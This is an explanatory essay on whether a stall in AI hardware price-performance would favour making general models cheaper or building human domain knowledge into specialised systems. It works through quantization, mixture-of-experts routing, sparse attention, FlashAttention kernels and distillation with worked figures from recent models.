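# Making general AI cheaper versus building in human knowledge: which a hardware stall would reward

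## Two kinds of engineering and the idea of a hardware stall

Artificial intelligence needs computation, which costs money. Training a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards occupies more. Chipmakers have lowered the cost of computation for decades. AI engineers can also save computation in two ways. They can make a general learning system cheaper to train and run, or they can build what people already know about a subject, such as chess or the sounds of English, into a system made for that subject, so that the system has less to work out.

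People often treat making general AI more efficient and building in human knowledge as the same "clever engineering", and contrast both with raw computing power. Grouping them does little harm while hardware keeps improving, but it confuses the question of what would happen if hardware stopped improving. Some expect hand-built systems for particular subjects to return. Others expect general systems to keep improving through methods that need less computing power. A third group doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of work well enough to ask the question.

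### The same photographs, recognised two ways

A *general learner* is a system, such as a large language model, that acquires its abilities from data or experience through a method not designed for any one subject. A *domain* is one subject or kind of task, such as chess, weather or tax law. *Efficiency engineering* reduces the computation a general learner needs without adding knowledge about a particular domain. In *knowledge engineering*, people build what they know about a domain into a system as rules, features or structure.

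Both kinds of engineering have been common in image recognition. Before neural networks took over, many vision programs relied on SIFT features, which describe a picture by the directions in which brightness changes around its distinctive points. This was knowledge engineering, because a person had decided what matters in a picture, worked out how to express it so that it survives rotation and resizing, and put it in the program.

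AlexNet, the neural network that set off the current wave of AI in 2012, learned its own features from labelled photographs in a collection called ImageNet. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks and counted the FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part) each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which meant having the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, a halving every 16 months. The exact figure depends on how much of AlexNet's training is counted. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and using only those 62 passes as the baseline gives a 30-fold reduction.

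Hernandez and Brown credit the savings mostly to skipping some of a network's connections, keeping the numbers inside it in a steady range, adding shortcuts past its layers, choosing a sensible size, and letting a program search for good designs. These are all efficiency engineering, because none of them builds in knowledge of what the network should recognize, such as what a dog looks like.

A technique counts as general if the work already put into it would still save computation on an unrelated task. SIFT was built for images and doesn't help with translating sentences, but the networks that now handle language still benefit from shortcuts past layers. Hernandez and Brown call the main sources of their 44-fold gain "relatively task-agnostic", though they add that algorithmic progress has a domain-specific part and that they don't know how far the trend carries over to tasks such as reasoning.

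The test applies to the engineering work, because the finished system can be misleading about which kind of engineering produced it. Suppose engineers train a small model to imitate a large one, but only on chess. The small model is useless for tax law, but engineers can reuse the training procedure there without writing down anything about tax. So a narrow system need not be a knowledge-engineered one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes this point with protein folding, where builders need to know less and less about proteins but still gain by concentrating on them.

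Some techniques fall between the two kinds. Convolution, a standard component of image networks, builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the frame. These assumptions carry over to sound and Go boards, but hardly at all to tax law. So the test places techniques on a scale, though most fall well towards one end.

### Sutton's essay and its parenthesis

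Much of the argument about built-in knowledge goes back to Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually outperform methods based on human knowledge of the domain, and by a large margin. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years on the special structure of chess. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that used less of this knowledge and much more computation. Sutton's examples of knowledge-based methods in vision include SIFT features and edge detectors.

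Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially. This generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Building in knowledge improves a system straight away. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one with built-in knowledge, whose gains level off. Built-in knowledge can even hold a system back, because it tends to complicate the system in ways that make extra computation less useful. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but in practice they compete for researchers' time.

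Sutton remarks in passing that most researchers have worked as if the available computation were constant, in which case using human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". He says this to explain a mistake, and he hedges with "one of the only". Taken at face value, though, the remark implies that building in human knowledge would improve performance during a hardware stall.

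What the parenthesis passes over is efficiency engineering. A simple product makes the gap visible:

*effective compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency*

The middle factor is *hardware price-performance*. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of units of computation that the methods of a base year would need to match what today's methods do with one unit. If a new method reaches the old result with half the arithmetic, algorithmic efficiency doubles.

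Several groups use a version of this product. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) splits it into two steps. An investment *i* buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ represents hardware price-performance, and that budget yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ represents algorithmic efficiency. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research organisation Epoch AI, a unit of effective compute costs 1/(*H* × *S*), where *H* is hardware efficiency and *S* is software efficiency, so doubling either one halves the cost. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the raw computation in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and each operation came to do about 25 times as much, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They call that last estimate speculative.

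Knowledge engineering also fits into the product, as an extra multiplier on algorithmic efficiency that applies in a single domain and equals 1 in all others.

In Sutton's world of constant computation, dollars spent times computation per dollar stays fixed, but algorithmic efficiency can still improve. Better methods cut the computation needed to train image classifiers by a factor of 44 over seven years, a period in which Moore's law at its original rate would have delivered a factor of 11. Epoch AI's modellers point out that a better algorithm also has a wider effect than a better chip, because it gets more out of every chip already installed, while a better chip helps only those who buy it.

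As an invented example, suppose a hand-built system starts with a lead worth a factor of ten in computation, gains nothing afterwards, and competes with a general learner whose budget is fixed. If hardware price-performance rises 49% a year, roughly its recent pace, hardware alone erases the lead in just under six years. At 6% a year it takes about 40 years, so a stall seems to strongly favor the hand-built system. But if algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every 16 months, the general learner would catch up in about four and a half years with no hardware progress at all. That assumption is generous, since researchers achieved the 16-month doubling while their chips were improving and their budgets growing. Still, for the claim in the parenthesis to hold, efficiency gains would have to stop or nearly stop once hardware progress did.

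The product is a simplification because it treats algorithmic efficiency as a single number. Epoch AI's modellers acknowledge that this leaves out how much an improvement's value can vary with the size of the training run.

### Cleverness against brute force

Commentators often draw Sutton's distinction in a different place. *Bitter Economics* (Casado, 2025), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), restates the lesson as advice to choose compute when deciding between "clever algorithms, clever engineering, and brute force compute". An investor's essay isn't evidence about which methods work, but this one clearly lumps the two kinds of engineering together. Sutton contrasts human knowledge of a domain with search and learning, which are algorithms, some of them very clever. Casado even credits part of the success of brute force to developers' ability to spread training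 over many GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Doing so took a great deal of clever engineering, which easily passes the swap test.

If all clever engineering is treated as the opposite of adding compute, every efficiency gain looks like a defeat for the bitter lesson. This happened in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention for strong models trained cheaply on restricted hardware. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025), a Fast Company article, presented the work as a blow to the belief that more computing power is the best route to smarter models. Nirghin, in *Clever architecture over raw compute*, went further and took it as proof that the future of AI isn't about throwing more compute at problems.

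DeepSeek's work may have affected the business case for buying chips, but it doesn't affect Sutton's claim about human knowledge. Mohanty (2025), in *The DeepSeek Series*, sorts the company's papers into work on cost and memory efficiency, joint design of software and hardware for training on limited machines, and large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), all of which are general methods. Sussmilch, in *Beyond the Bitter Lesson*, makes the same observation about quantization (storing a network's numbers with fewer bits), mixture of experts (sending each piece of text through only a few of a network's many parts) and Flash Attention (a faster low-level program for one of a language model's main operations). None of these techniques involves hand-coding knowledge of a particular subject, such as chess openings. Sussmilch also complains that "leveraging computation"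 is vague enough to describe almost any successful method after the fact. That criticism is fair, and it is a good reason to apply the swap test to the technique instead of arguing about the phrase.

Efficiency gains do count against a narrower claim, the slogan "scale is all you need" that grew up around Sutton's essay. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a dissertation on efficient network design, argues that scale is necessary but insufficient. The 44-fold saving on ImageNet is enough to refute the slogan, but it has no bearing on whether SIFT features were worth developing.

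People also make this mistake starting from the hardware. They reason that if the bitter lesson depends on falling costs, hand-built systems should return when costs stop falling. Sutton's parenthesis can be read this way, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks brought up the slowing of Moore's law in an early reply to the essay. Kellblog's *The Brute-Force Era of AI (and What Comes After)* treats following the bitter lesson as the habit of a period with plentiful chips, and predicts a second phase in which people who cannot add GPUs learn to get more from the ones they have. This is a forecast of efficiency engineering, but a reader who doesn't distinguish efficiency from expert knowledge will easily take it as a forecast of expert-built systems too.

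The prediction that hand-built systems would return may still be right, but it assumes that once hardware stops improving, an hour spent writing in knowledge achieves more than an hour spent making general learners cheaper. A slowdown in chips does not by itself establish that assumption.

### What would count as a stall

A *hardware stall* is a long period in which hardware price-performance hardly improves, however much people spend in total. This is a weaker condition than Sutton's constant computation, because a developer can still get more computation by paying more. So even someone who accepts Sutton's parenthetical claim about constant computation has to argue separately that it holds in a stall.

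For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted dollars spent on them. Performance per dollar grew about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to a single Nvidia product line, the H100 and H200. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over the market.

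The flat stretch in price-performance shows why it should be tracked separately from spending. By Epoch AI's figures, summed by quarter, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $27 billion in the second quarter of 2024. The computing power they bought per quarter rose more than sevenfold, almost entirely because they spent more. Those six quarters look more like a gap between chip generations than a stall, and developers who expect a better chip next year have little reason to change how they build systems.

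Some of the choices behind the series affect what a stall in it would mean. Epoch AI uses peak performance from specification sheets and multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip does not score higher just for doing more operations on shorter numbers. Savings from quantization and from better low-level programs therefore belong under algorithmic efficiency. (Hernandez and Brown left both out of their count, one of several reasons to think 44-fold is low.) The series also depends on prices, so a price war could raise measured price-performance without anyone designing a better chip. Epoch AI lists Google's own TPU v6e chip at what Google pays to procure it, and at that price the chip delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, partly because Google pays no Nvidia margin.

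Total spending can rise quickly whether or not hardware stalls. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Both figures combine the amount of money spent with what each dollar buys.

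The hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company depends on how many other customers want to use it at that time. Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), found that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, was apparently growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Such a shortage can push rental prices up, as happened in 2026, even while chips keep becoming better value for buyers.

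The price of using a finished model reflects still more factors. *The Price of Progress (2025)* isolates the effect of better methods by taking the fall in prices for models with downloadable weights, where competition keeps margins low, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall is about threefold a year. If that pace held, AI services would keep getting cheaper during a hardware stall, so their falling prices are poor evidence that hardware is still improving.

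No lasting stall has happened. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, but better hardware has arrived since. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reported for Nvidia that its Vera Rubin system processes up to 30 times as much per megawatt as the previous GB300 system on coding tasks done by AI agents, at a thirty-fifth of the cost per token. Nvidia produced these figures itself on a workload it chose, so they are better evidence that hardware has improved than of how much.

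Counting operations may also understate what recent chips can do. Epoch AI notes that the speed at which chips read from memory often limits a running model, which leaves extra arithmetic capacity unused. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November 2026, Li combined this index with chip sales. The world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models that work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity on 8-bit numbers had grown 2.6-fold. Both totals depend on how many chips people bought as well as how good the chips were, but their ratio implies that each unit of 8-bit arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. Price-performance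 in plain operations could therefore stop improving while chips kept getting better at the work people buy them for, so anyone declaring a stall would have to check both.

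## How general learners are made cheaper

Engineers make language models cheaper mainly through quantization, sparsity, faster kernels and distillation. A chip running a model must store the model's *weights* (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), move them from memory to its arithmetic circuits, and do the arithmetic. The techniques reduce different parts of this work, so their value depends on which part is slowest.

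### Fewer bits per number

A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. The chip has to read every weight once to write one token. If its memory delivers 3 terabytes per second, that takes about 47 milliseconds at 16 bits and 12 at 4 bits. A user with the chip to themselves would therefore get at most 21 tokens a second from the 16-bit version and 86 from the 4-bit one.

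Four bits allow only 16 patterns, which in the usual 4-bit floating-point format stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Real weights rarely equal any of these values, so engineers divide the weights into small blocks and store a scale factor with each block, chosen so that dividing by it turns the block's largest weight into 6. If that weight is 0.12, the scale factor is 0.02. A weight of 0.045 in the same block becomes 2.25 and rounds to 2, which the chip converts back to 0.04 by multiplying by the scale factor. One unusually large weight can make the rounding errors in its block much larger. If the largest weight were 1.2, the scale factor would be 0.2, and 0.045 would become 0.225 and round to zero.

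In a smaller block, an outlier reduces the precision of fewer neighbouring weights, but smaller blocks need more scale factors. Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 weights an 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per weight. The 70-billion-weight model would then take about 39 GB and 13 milliseconds. The procedure depends only on the weights' magnitudes, so it is the same for a chess network and a language model.

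Rounding a finished model is easier than training in 4 bits, because training makes many tiny corrections to the weights and rounding errors can build up. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the matrix multiplications in 4 bits. It also trained the same model in 8 bits for comparison. The 4-bit model's error in predicting unseen text was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions from many subjects, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better in mathematics but worse in coding, where it averaged 56.7 against 59.5. Nvidia suspects the coding gap is due to noise in the tests.

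Training broke down when the engineers put all of the network's linear layers (its main matrix multiplications) in 4 bits, so they kept 16% of those layers in 16 bits. They also left attention, described below, at its original precision and kept a master copy of the weights in 32 bits. They rounded the corrections at random, so that 2.25 would become 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, making the rounding correct on average. Always rounding to the nearest value would lose small corrections that all point the same way.

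*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared several such recipes on models with 8 and 30 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Some high-precision layers were still necessary, but the best recipe came closer to matching 16-bit training than any earlier 4-bit result that its developers knew of at that scale.

How much time this saves depends on the chip. Nvidia's GB200 multiplies 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, and the GB300 three times as fast. But the 2025 study focused on accuracy and didn't measure how much faster a whole training run would be. The speedup also requires both numbers being multiplied to be in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, describes storing most weights in 4 bits but multiplying them by 8-bit numbers. Existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now DeepSeek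 saves memory and memory traffic but no arithmetic time. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

### Using part of the network for each token

The 70-billion-weight model is a *dense* network, meaning it uses every weight for every token. A *mixture of experts* replaces many of the network's large layers with sets of smaller sub-networks, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them.

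*GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how this works in Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each token reaches one of these layers as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get 896 scores, one per expert, adds a correction to each score, and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals. Each of these experts processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. Two other experts process every token.

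The correction keeps the work evenly spread among the experts. DeepSeek's models also use one, which the training program adjusts after each training step according to how much work each expert received. Without something like this, a few experts could process most of the tokens while the rest went unused.

*Kimi K3* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* describe models whose weights anyone can download. Each model uses only a small share of its weights at a time.

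| Model | Total weights | Active weights per token | Share active | Routed experts used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion when writing, 8 billion when reading | 2.9% or 1.4% | 6 of 384 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 4.3% | 8 of 256 |

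(DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs fewer weights for reading because most of the user's text passes through only the first 20 of its 40 layers.)

Each active weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore does about 98 billion operations per token, while a dense network with as many total weights would do 3.2 trillion, about 33 times as many. The real gain is smaller, because a dense network of that size would presumably also be a better model. The fair comparison is with a dense network of equal quality, and the gain over such a network varies with the scale of training.

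Sparsity doesn't save memory, because any expert might be needed for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an older model that uses 13 billion weights for each token but has to keep all 47 billion in memory. Even at 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 800 GB of memory.

The extra weights seem to store facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 55.2 before its final rounds of training, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with about a third as many weights, scored 42.3. The smaller model scored higher on the programming test HumanEval, 79.4 to 76.8. The two models also differ in design and training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

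Training is also less stable. While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in error, which they traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Routing seemed to make these values worse. The engineers responded by choosing each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the network. This added about 20% to training time while it was on, so they used it only for a while after a jump. They also capped the extreme values. Both remedies worked, though DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixtures of experts also overfit repeated data more than dense networks with the same number of active weights, in tests with up to about a billion active weights.

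Nobody assigns the sub-networks, or "experts", in these models to subjects such as law or biology. The router learns which experts to use as the rest of the model trains, and the resulting division of labour need not match any subject a person would name. In the first three expert layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's ID number, so the choice isn't learned.

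### Looking at part of the text

A language model can also be sparse in how it uses the text it has already read. In *attention*, the operation that lets one token draw on others, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to better matches. It stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. By the millionth token, the model has a million keys to compare in each layer, and the cache can be enormous.

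DeepSeek-V4-Pro alternates between two kinds of layer to avoid most of this work. One kind merges the cached keys and values of every four tokens into a single entry, which leaves about 250,000 entries for a million tokens. A small network called an indexer scores every entry against the current query in 4-bit arithmetic, and full attention then uses only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

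With a million tokens of text, the model does 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and needs a KV cache 10% as large, although it has more active weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache further by sharing one set of entries across several layers. The part of its cache that covers the whole text takes 890 bytes per token, or less than 1 GB for a million tokens. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic for the next token by only a quarter.

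The indexer may miss an entry that matters. DeepSeek's long-text scores rose from V3.2 to V4, but so much else changed between the two models that the scores don't isolate the effect of attending to less. MiniMax used a hybrid of attention methods that need less compute in an earlier model, but returned to full attention in every layer of M2 because it preferred full attention for large models. M2 handles texts of up to 192,000 tokens, a length at which full attention takes less compute than it does at a million.

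Keeping the latest 128 tokens uncompressed builds in the assumption that recent text usually matters most. Like the assumptions in convolution, it is about how the data are arranged, not about a subject such as law or chemistry.

### Moving less data

A *kernel* is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. Rewriting one can make a model much faster without changing its answers, often by cutting the time the chip spends fetching numbers from memory.

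In the 70-billion-weight model, each token takes 140 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 47 milliseconds. A company serving many users closes this gap by reading each weight once and applying it to a whole batch of requests. With about 330 requests in the batch, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading.

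Attention has a data problem of its own. If *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with *d* numbers per token, one attention *head* computes

*S* = *QK*ᵀ/√*d*, *P* = softmax(*S*), *O* = *PV*.

*S* holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by its row's total, so each row of *P* adds up to 1. For a text of 8,192 tokens, *S* has about 67 million entries. Every head in every layer needs its own *S*, and MiniMax-M2 has 48 heads in each of its 62 layers.

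At 16 bits each, 67 million entries take 134 MB. The fast shared memory on an Nvidia B200 totals only about 34 MB, by the figures in *FLAMIA* (2026), a paper on attention in 4-bit arithmetic. So a simple program writes *S* to the chip's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes *P*, and reads that back to multiply it by *V*. At 3 terabytes per second, these four transfers take 0.18 milliseconds per head. With *d* at 128, the arithmetic would take an H100 about 0.034 milliseconds, a fifth as long.

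The FlashAttention family of kernels never writes out the full matrix. It works through the keys in blocks small enough to stay on the chip, and the difficulty is that softmax needs the total of a whole row before the kernel has seen all of it. The solution is to keep a running maximum *m*, a running total *ℓ* and an unfinished output *O* for each row, and to correct them as each block of scores *s* and values *v* comes in:

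*m*′ = max(*m*, largest *s* in the block)

*ℓ*′ = *e*^(*m* − *m*′) *ℓ* + Σ *e*^(*s* − *m*′)

*O*′ = *e*^(*m* − *m*′) *O* + Σ *e*^(*s* − *m*′) *v*

After the last block, the kernel divides *O* by *ℓ*. Suppose a row has scores of 2 and 1 in its first block and 4 in its second. After the first block, *m* is 2 and *ℓ* is 1 + *e*⁻¹, or 1.368. The 4 raises the maximum, so the kernel multiplies the old total by *e*⁻², which gives 0.185, and adds 1 to get 1.185. Computing all three scores at once gives the same total, so apart from rounding, this kind of kernel does not reduce quality. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that the original FlashAttention is two to three times as fast as a standard implementation.

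In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to the B200. That chip does more than twice as much matrix arithmetic per second as the H100, but each of its processors can still compute only 16 exponentials per clock cycle, compared with 8,192 matrix operations. For a typical block, the exponentials in the softmax now take as long as the matrix multiplications. The team therefore computed 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on circuits that would otherwise have been partly idle, and skipped the correction step when the maximum had barely risen. The kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71% of the chip's theoretical peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library, although newer versions of that library have adopted many of the same techniques and caught up.

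In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) raised average speed by another 7.3% on FlashAttention-4's own 16-bit test cases. But one of the four kinds of test, the forward calculation in which each token draws only on earlier ones, became 1.5% slower.

Kernels for mixtures of experts have to work around a different delay, which comes from moving tokens between the many chips that hold the experts. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a single kernel that processes one group of experts while the tokens for the next group are still in transit. This made general use of the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong alternatives.

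AI systems now write competitive kernels. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes an entry in a contest at the MLSys 2026 conference whose AI-generated kernel for mixture-of-experts layers ran 1.71 times as fast as the baseline from FlashInfer, an established library. The top reported score in the contest's agent-assisted track was 1.68. In *AutoKernel* (2026), an agent repeatedly writes a version of a kernel, times it and keeps it only if it is faster, getting through 300 to 400 experiments overnight.

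Such results can depend heavily on what was timed. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), kernels written by coding agents ran twice as fast as FlashAttention-4 on a set of short, unusual cases. Most of the difference was time spent in the Python code that launches FlashAttention-4, which is noticeable when the kernel itself runs for only 50 to 100 millionths of a second. With launch time excluded, the two ran at nearly the same speed.

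Writing a fast kernel takes a lot of expert knowledge, all of it about chips. FlashAttention-4 relies on facts about exponential circuits and on-chip memory, and it would speed up attention over protein sequences as readily as over legal contracts. Knowledge about one chip may not carry over to another, since FlashAttention-3, written for the H100, does not run on a B200.

### Learning from a larger model

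*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, which is much more information than ordinary training provides, where the model is given only the token that came next in the text. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%, from which the student learns that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than an unrelated word like "banana".

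A common loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, combines the two signals:

loss = (1 − *α*) × (−log *q*(actual next token)) + *α* × Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

*p* is the teacher's probabilities, *q* is the student's, and *α* sets the teacher's weight. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. If the student gave Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and everything else 10%, the divergence would be about 0.23. The formula contains no knowledge of any particular subject.

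Distillation saves computing resources when people use the student model. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) turned a mixture of experts with 30.5 billion weights, 3.3 billion of them active, into a dense student with 3.3 billion. The student does about as much arithmetic per token as its teacher but needs a ninth of the memory.

Distillation requires a trained teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when the method is worthwhile, using a formula that predicts a student's performance from the computing budget and how it is divided between student and teacher. If a suitable teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which grows with the size of the student. If the teacher has to be trained for a single student,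 it is better to use the whole budget to train the student in the ordinary way. Distillation therefore reduces the computation needed to pass existing abilities on to other models, but a developer without a teacher cannot use it to reduce the computation needed to produce those abilities the first time.

A teacher can be weaker than its student and still improve it. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion weights, each on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and used them to teach students that saw 50 billion tokens. Larger and longer-trained teachers generally helped more, but with a well-chosen *α*, even teachers smaller than the student or trained on less text could improve it.

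When a general model is made cheaper, it usually loses breadth. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) cut a model to half its size and distilled the full model into the smaller one for a single task. Smaller models trained only on the full model's final answers lost more general knowledge as the amount of task data increased. Those also trained on its written reasoning recovered some of what the cut had removed. Distillation can also pass on traits of the original model unintentionally.

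DeepSeek uses distillation to combine several models into one. For V4, its engineers trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and then trained a single student model on all of them. The student generated its own text, and the training program compared its probabilities for that text with a specialist's, using the divergence with *p* and *q* swapped. That version mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. People chose the subjects, the training data and the criteria for success, so some human judgment about each subject went into the specialists, but the distillation step added no more.

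### Which savings multiply

Savings multiply when they reduce different factors of the same quantity. For one request, the bytes a chip reads per token equal the number of active weights times the bytes per weight. For a dense 16-bit network as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the chip would read 3.2 TB per token. Using only 49 billion active weights at 4 bits each reduces that to about 25 GB, a 131-fold reduction. Sparsity contributes a factor of 33 and quantization a factor of four.

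If a batch of 256 requests each pick 6 of 384 experts, and the picks are spread evenly, the chips read about 98% of the experts at every step. Sparsity then saves almost no reading, though it still saves arithmetic, and quantization still cuts the bytes read by a factor of four.

The KV cache is an especially clear example of how savings multiply. Its size is the product of three numbers that engineers can reduce: the size of each entry, the number of entries per layer, and the number of layers that keep their own cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's. Storing most of it in 4 bits instead of 8 nearly halved it, so changes to the network's design must account for roughly another factor of two.

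Savings overlap when one technique shrinks the part that another speeds up. Suppose attention takes half of a model's running time. A kernel that doubles the speed of attention makes the model 1.33 times as fast, and sparse attention that removes nine-tenths of the work makes it 1.82 times as fast. A model with both is only 1.9 times as fast, not the 2.42 times that multiplying the two would give, because sparse attention leaves little work for the kernel to speed up.

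Quantization runs into the same limit. Matrix multiplications typically take 60 to 80% of the time on the chip, according to *AutoKernel*. If 4-bit arithmetic doubles their speed and changes nothing else, the whole model runs 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. To get more, engineers have to speed up the rest as well. *FLAMIA* started from a 4-bit version of FlashAttention-4 and added a faster way to compute its exponentials. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from quantization and how much from the kernel.

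Multiplying published factors together can also count the same saving twice. DeepSeek's figure of 27% of the arithmetic at a million tokens is in 8-bit equivalents, so it already includes some of the benefit of 4-bit numbers, and multiplying it by a separate factor for quantization would count that part again. Measuring the whole system avoids this problem but makes it harder to tell how much each change contributed. Kimi K3's developers estimate that its new attention design, sparser experts, and better training and data recipes together made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, and they give only the combined figure.

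## The case that a stall would reward built-in knowledge

The main argument for hand-built systems in a hardware stall is economic. Expert knowledge can replace computation, but the saving shrinks every year while computation keeps getting cheaper. In a stall, it would stop shrinking. Whether experts would then be worth hiring depends on how much work it takes to put their knowledge into a system, which varies widely.

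### A rule, a feature and a symmetry

The easiest way to build in knowledge is to write a rule. Developers of language models train them on text from the web, much of it junk, and one common filter keeps a page only if it contains at least two occurrences of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied this rule to a sample of web text in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, about half survived. Anyone who knows English could write the rule in a few minutes. But it also throws out good pages in Finnish, so someone has to write another rule for Finnish.

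A hand-designed feature takes more thought. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by about 8,000 features. One concerned rooks, which are worth more on a column with no pawns in the way. A pawn that can capture an enemy pawn may soon leave the column, so Deep Blue gave a rook behind such a pawn about half the credit for an open column. Deep Blue's designers, quoted by the physicist Michael Nielsen, said this feature was critical in the second game of the match. Many other features came from experts who studied games that the machine's predecessors had lost. If each feature took one hour to invent, program and test, which is surely too little, all 8,000 would take one person about four years of full-time work.

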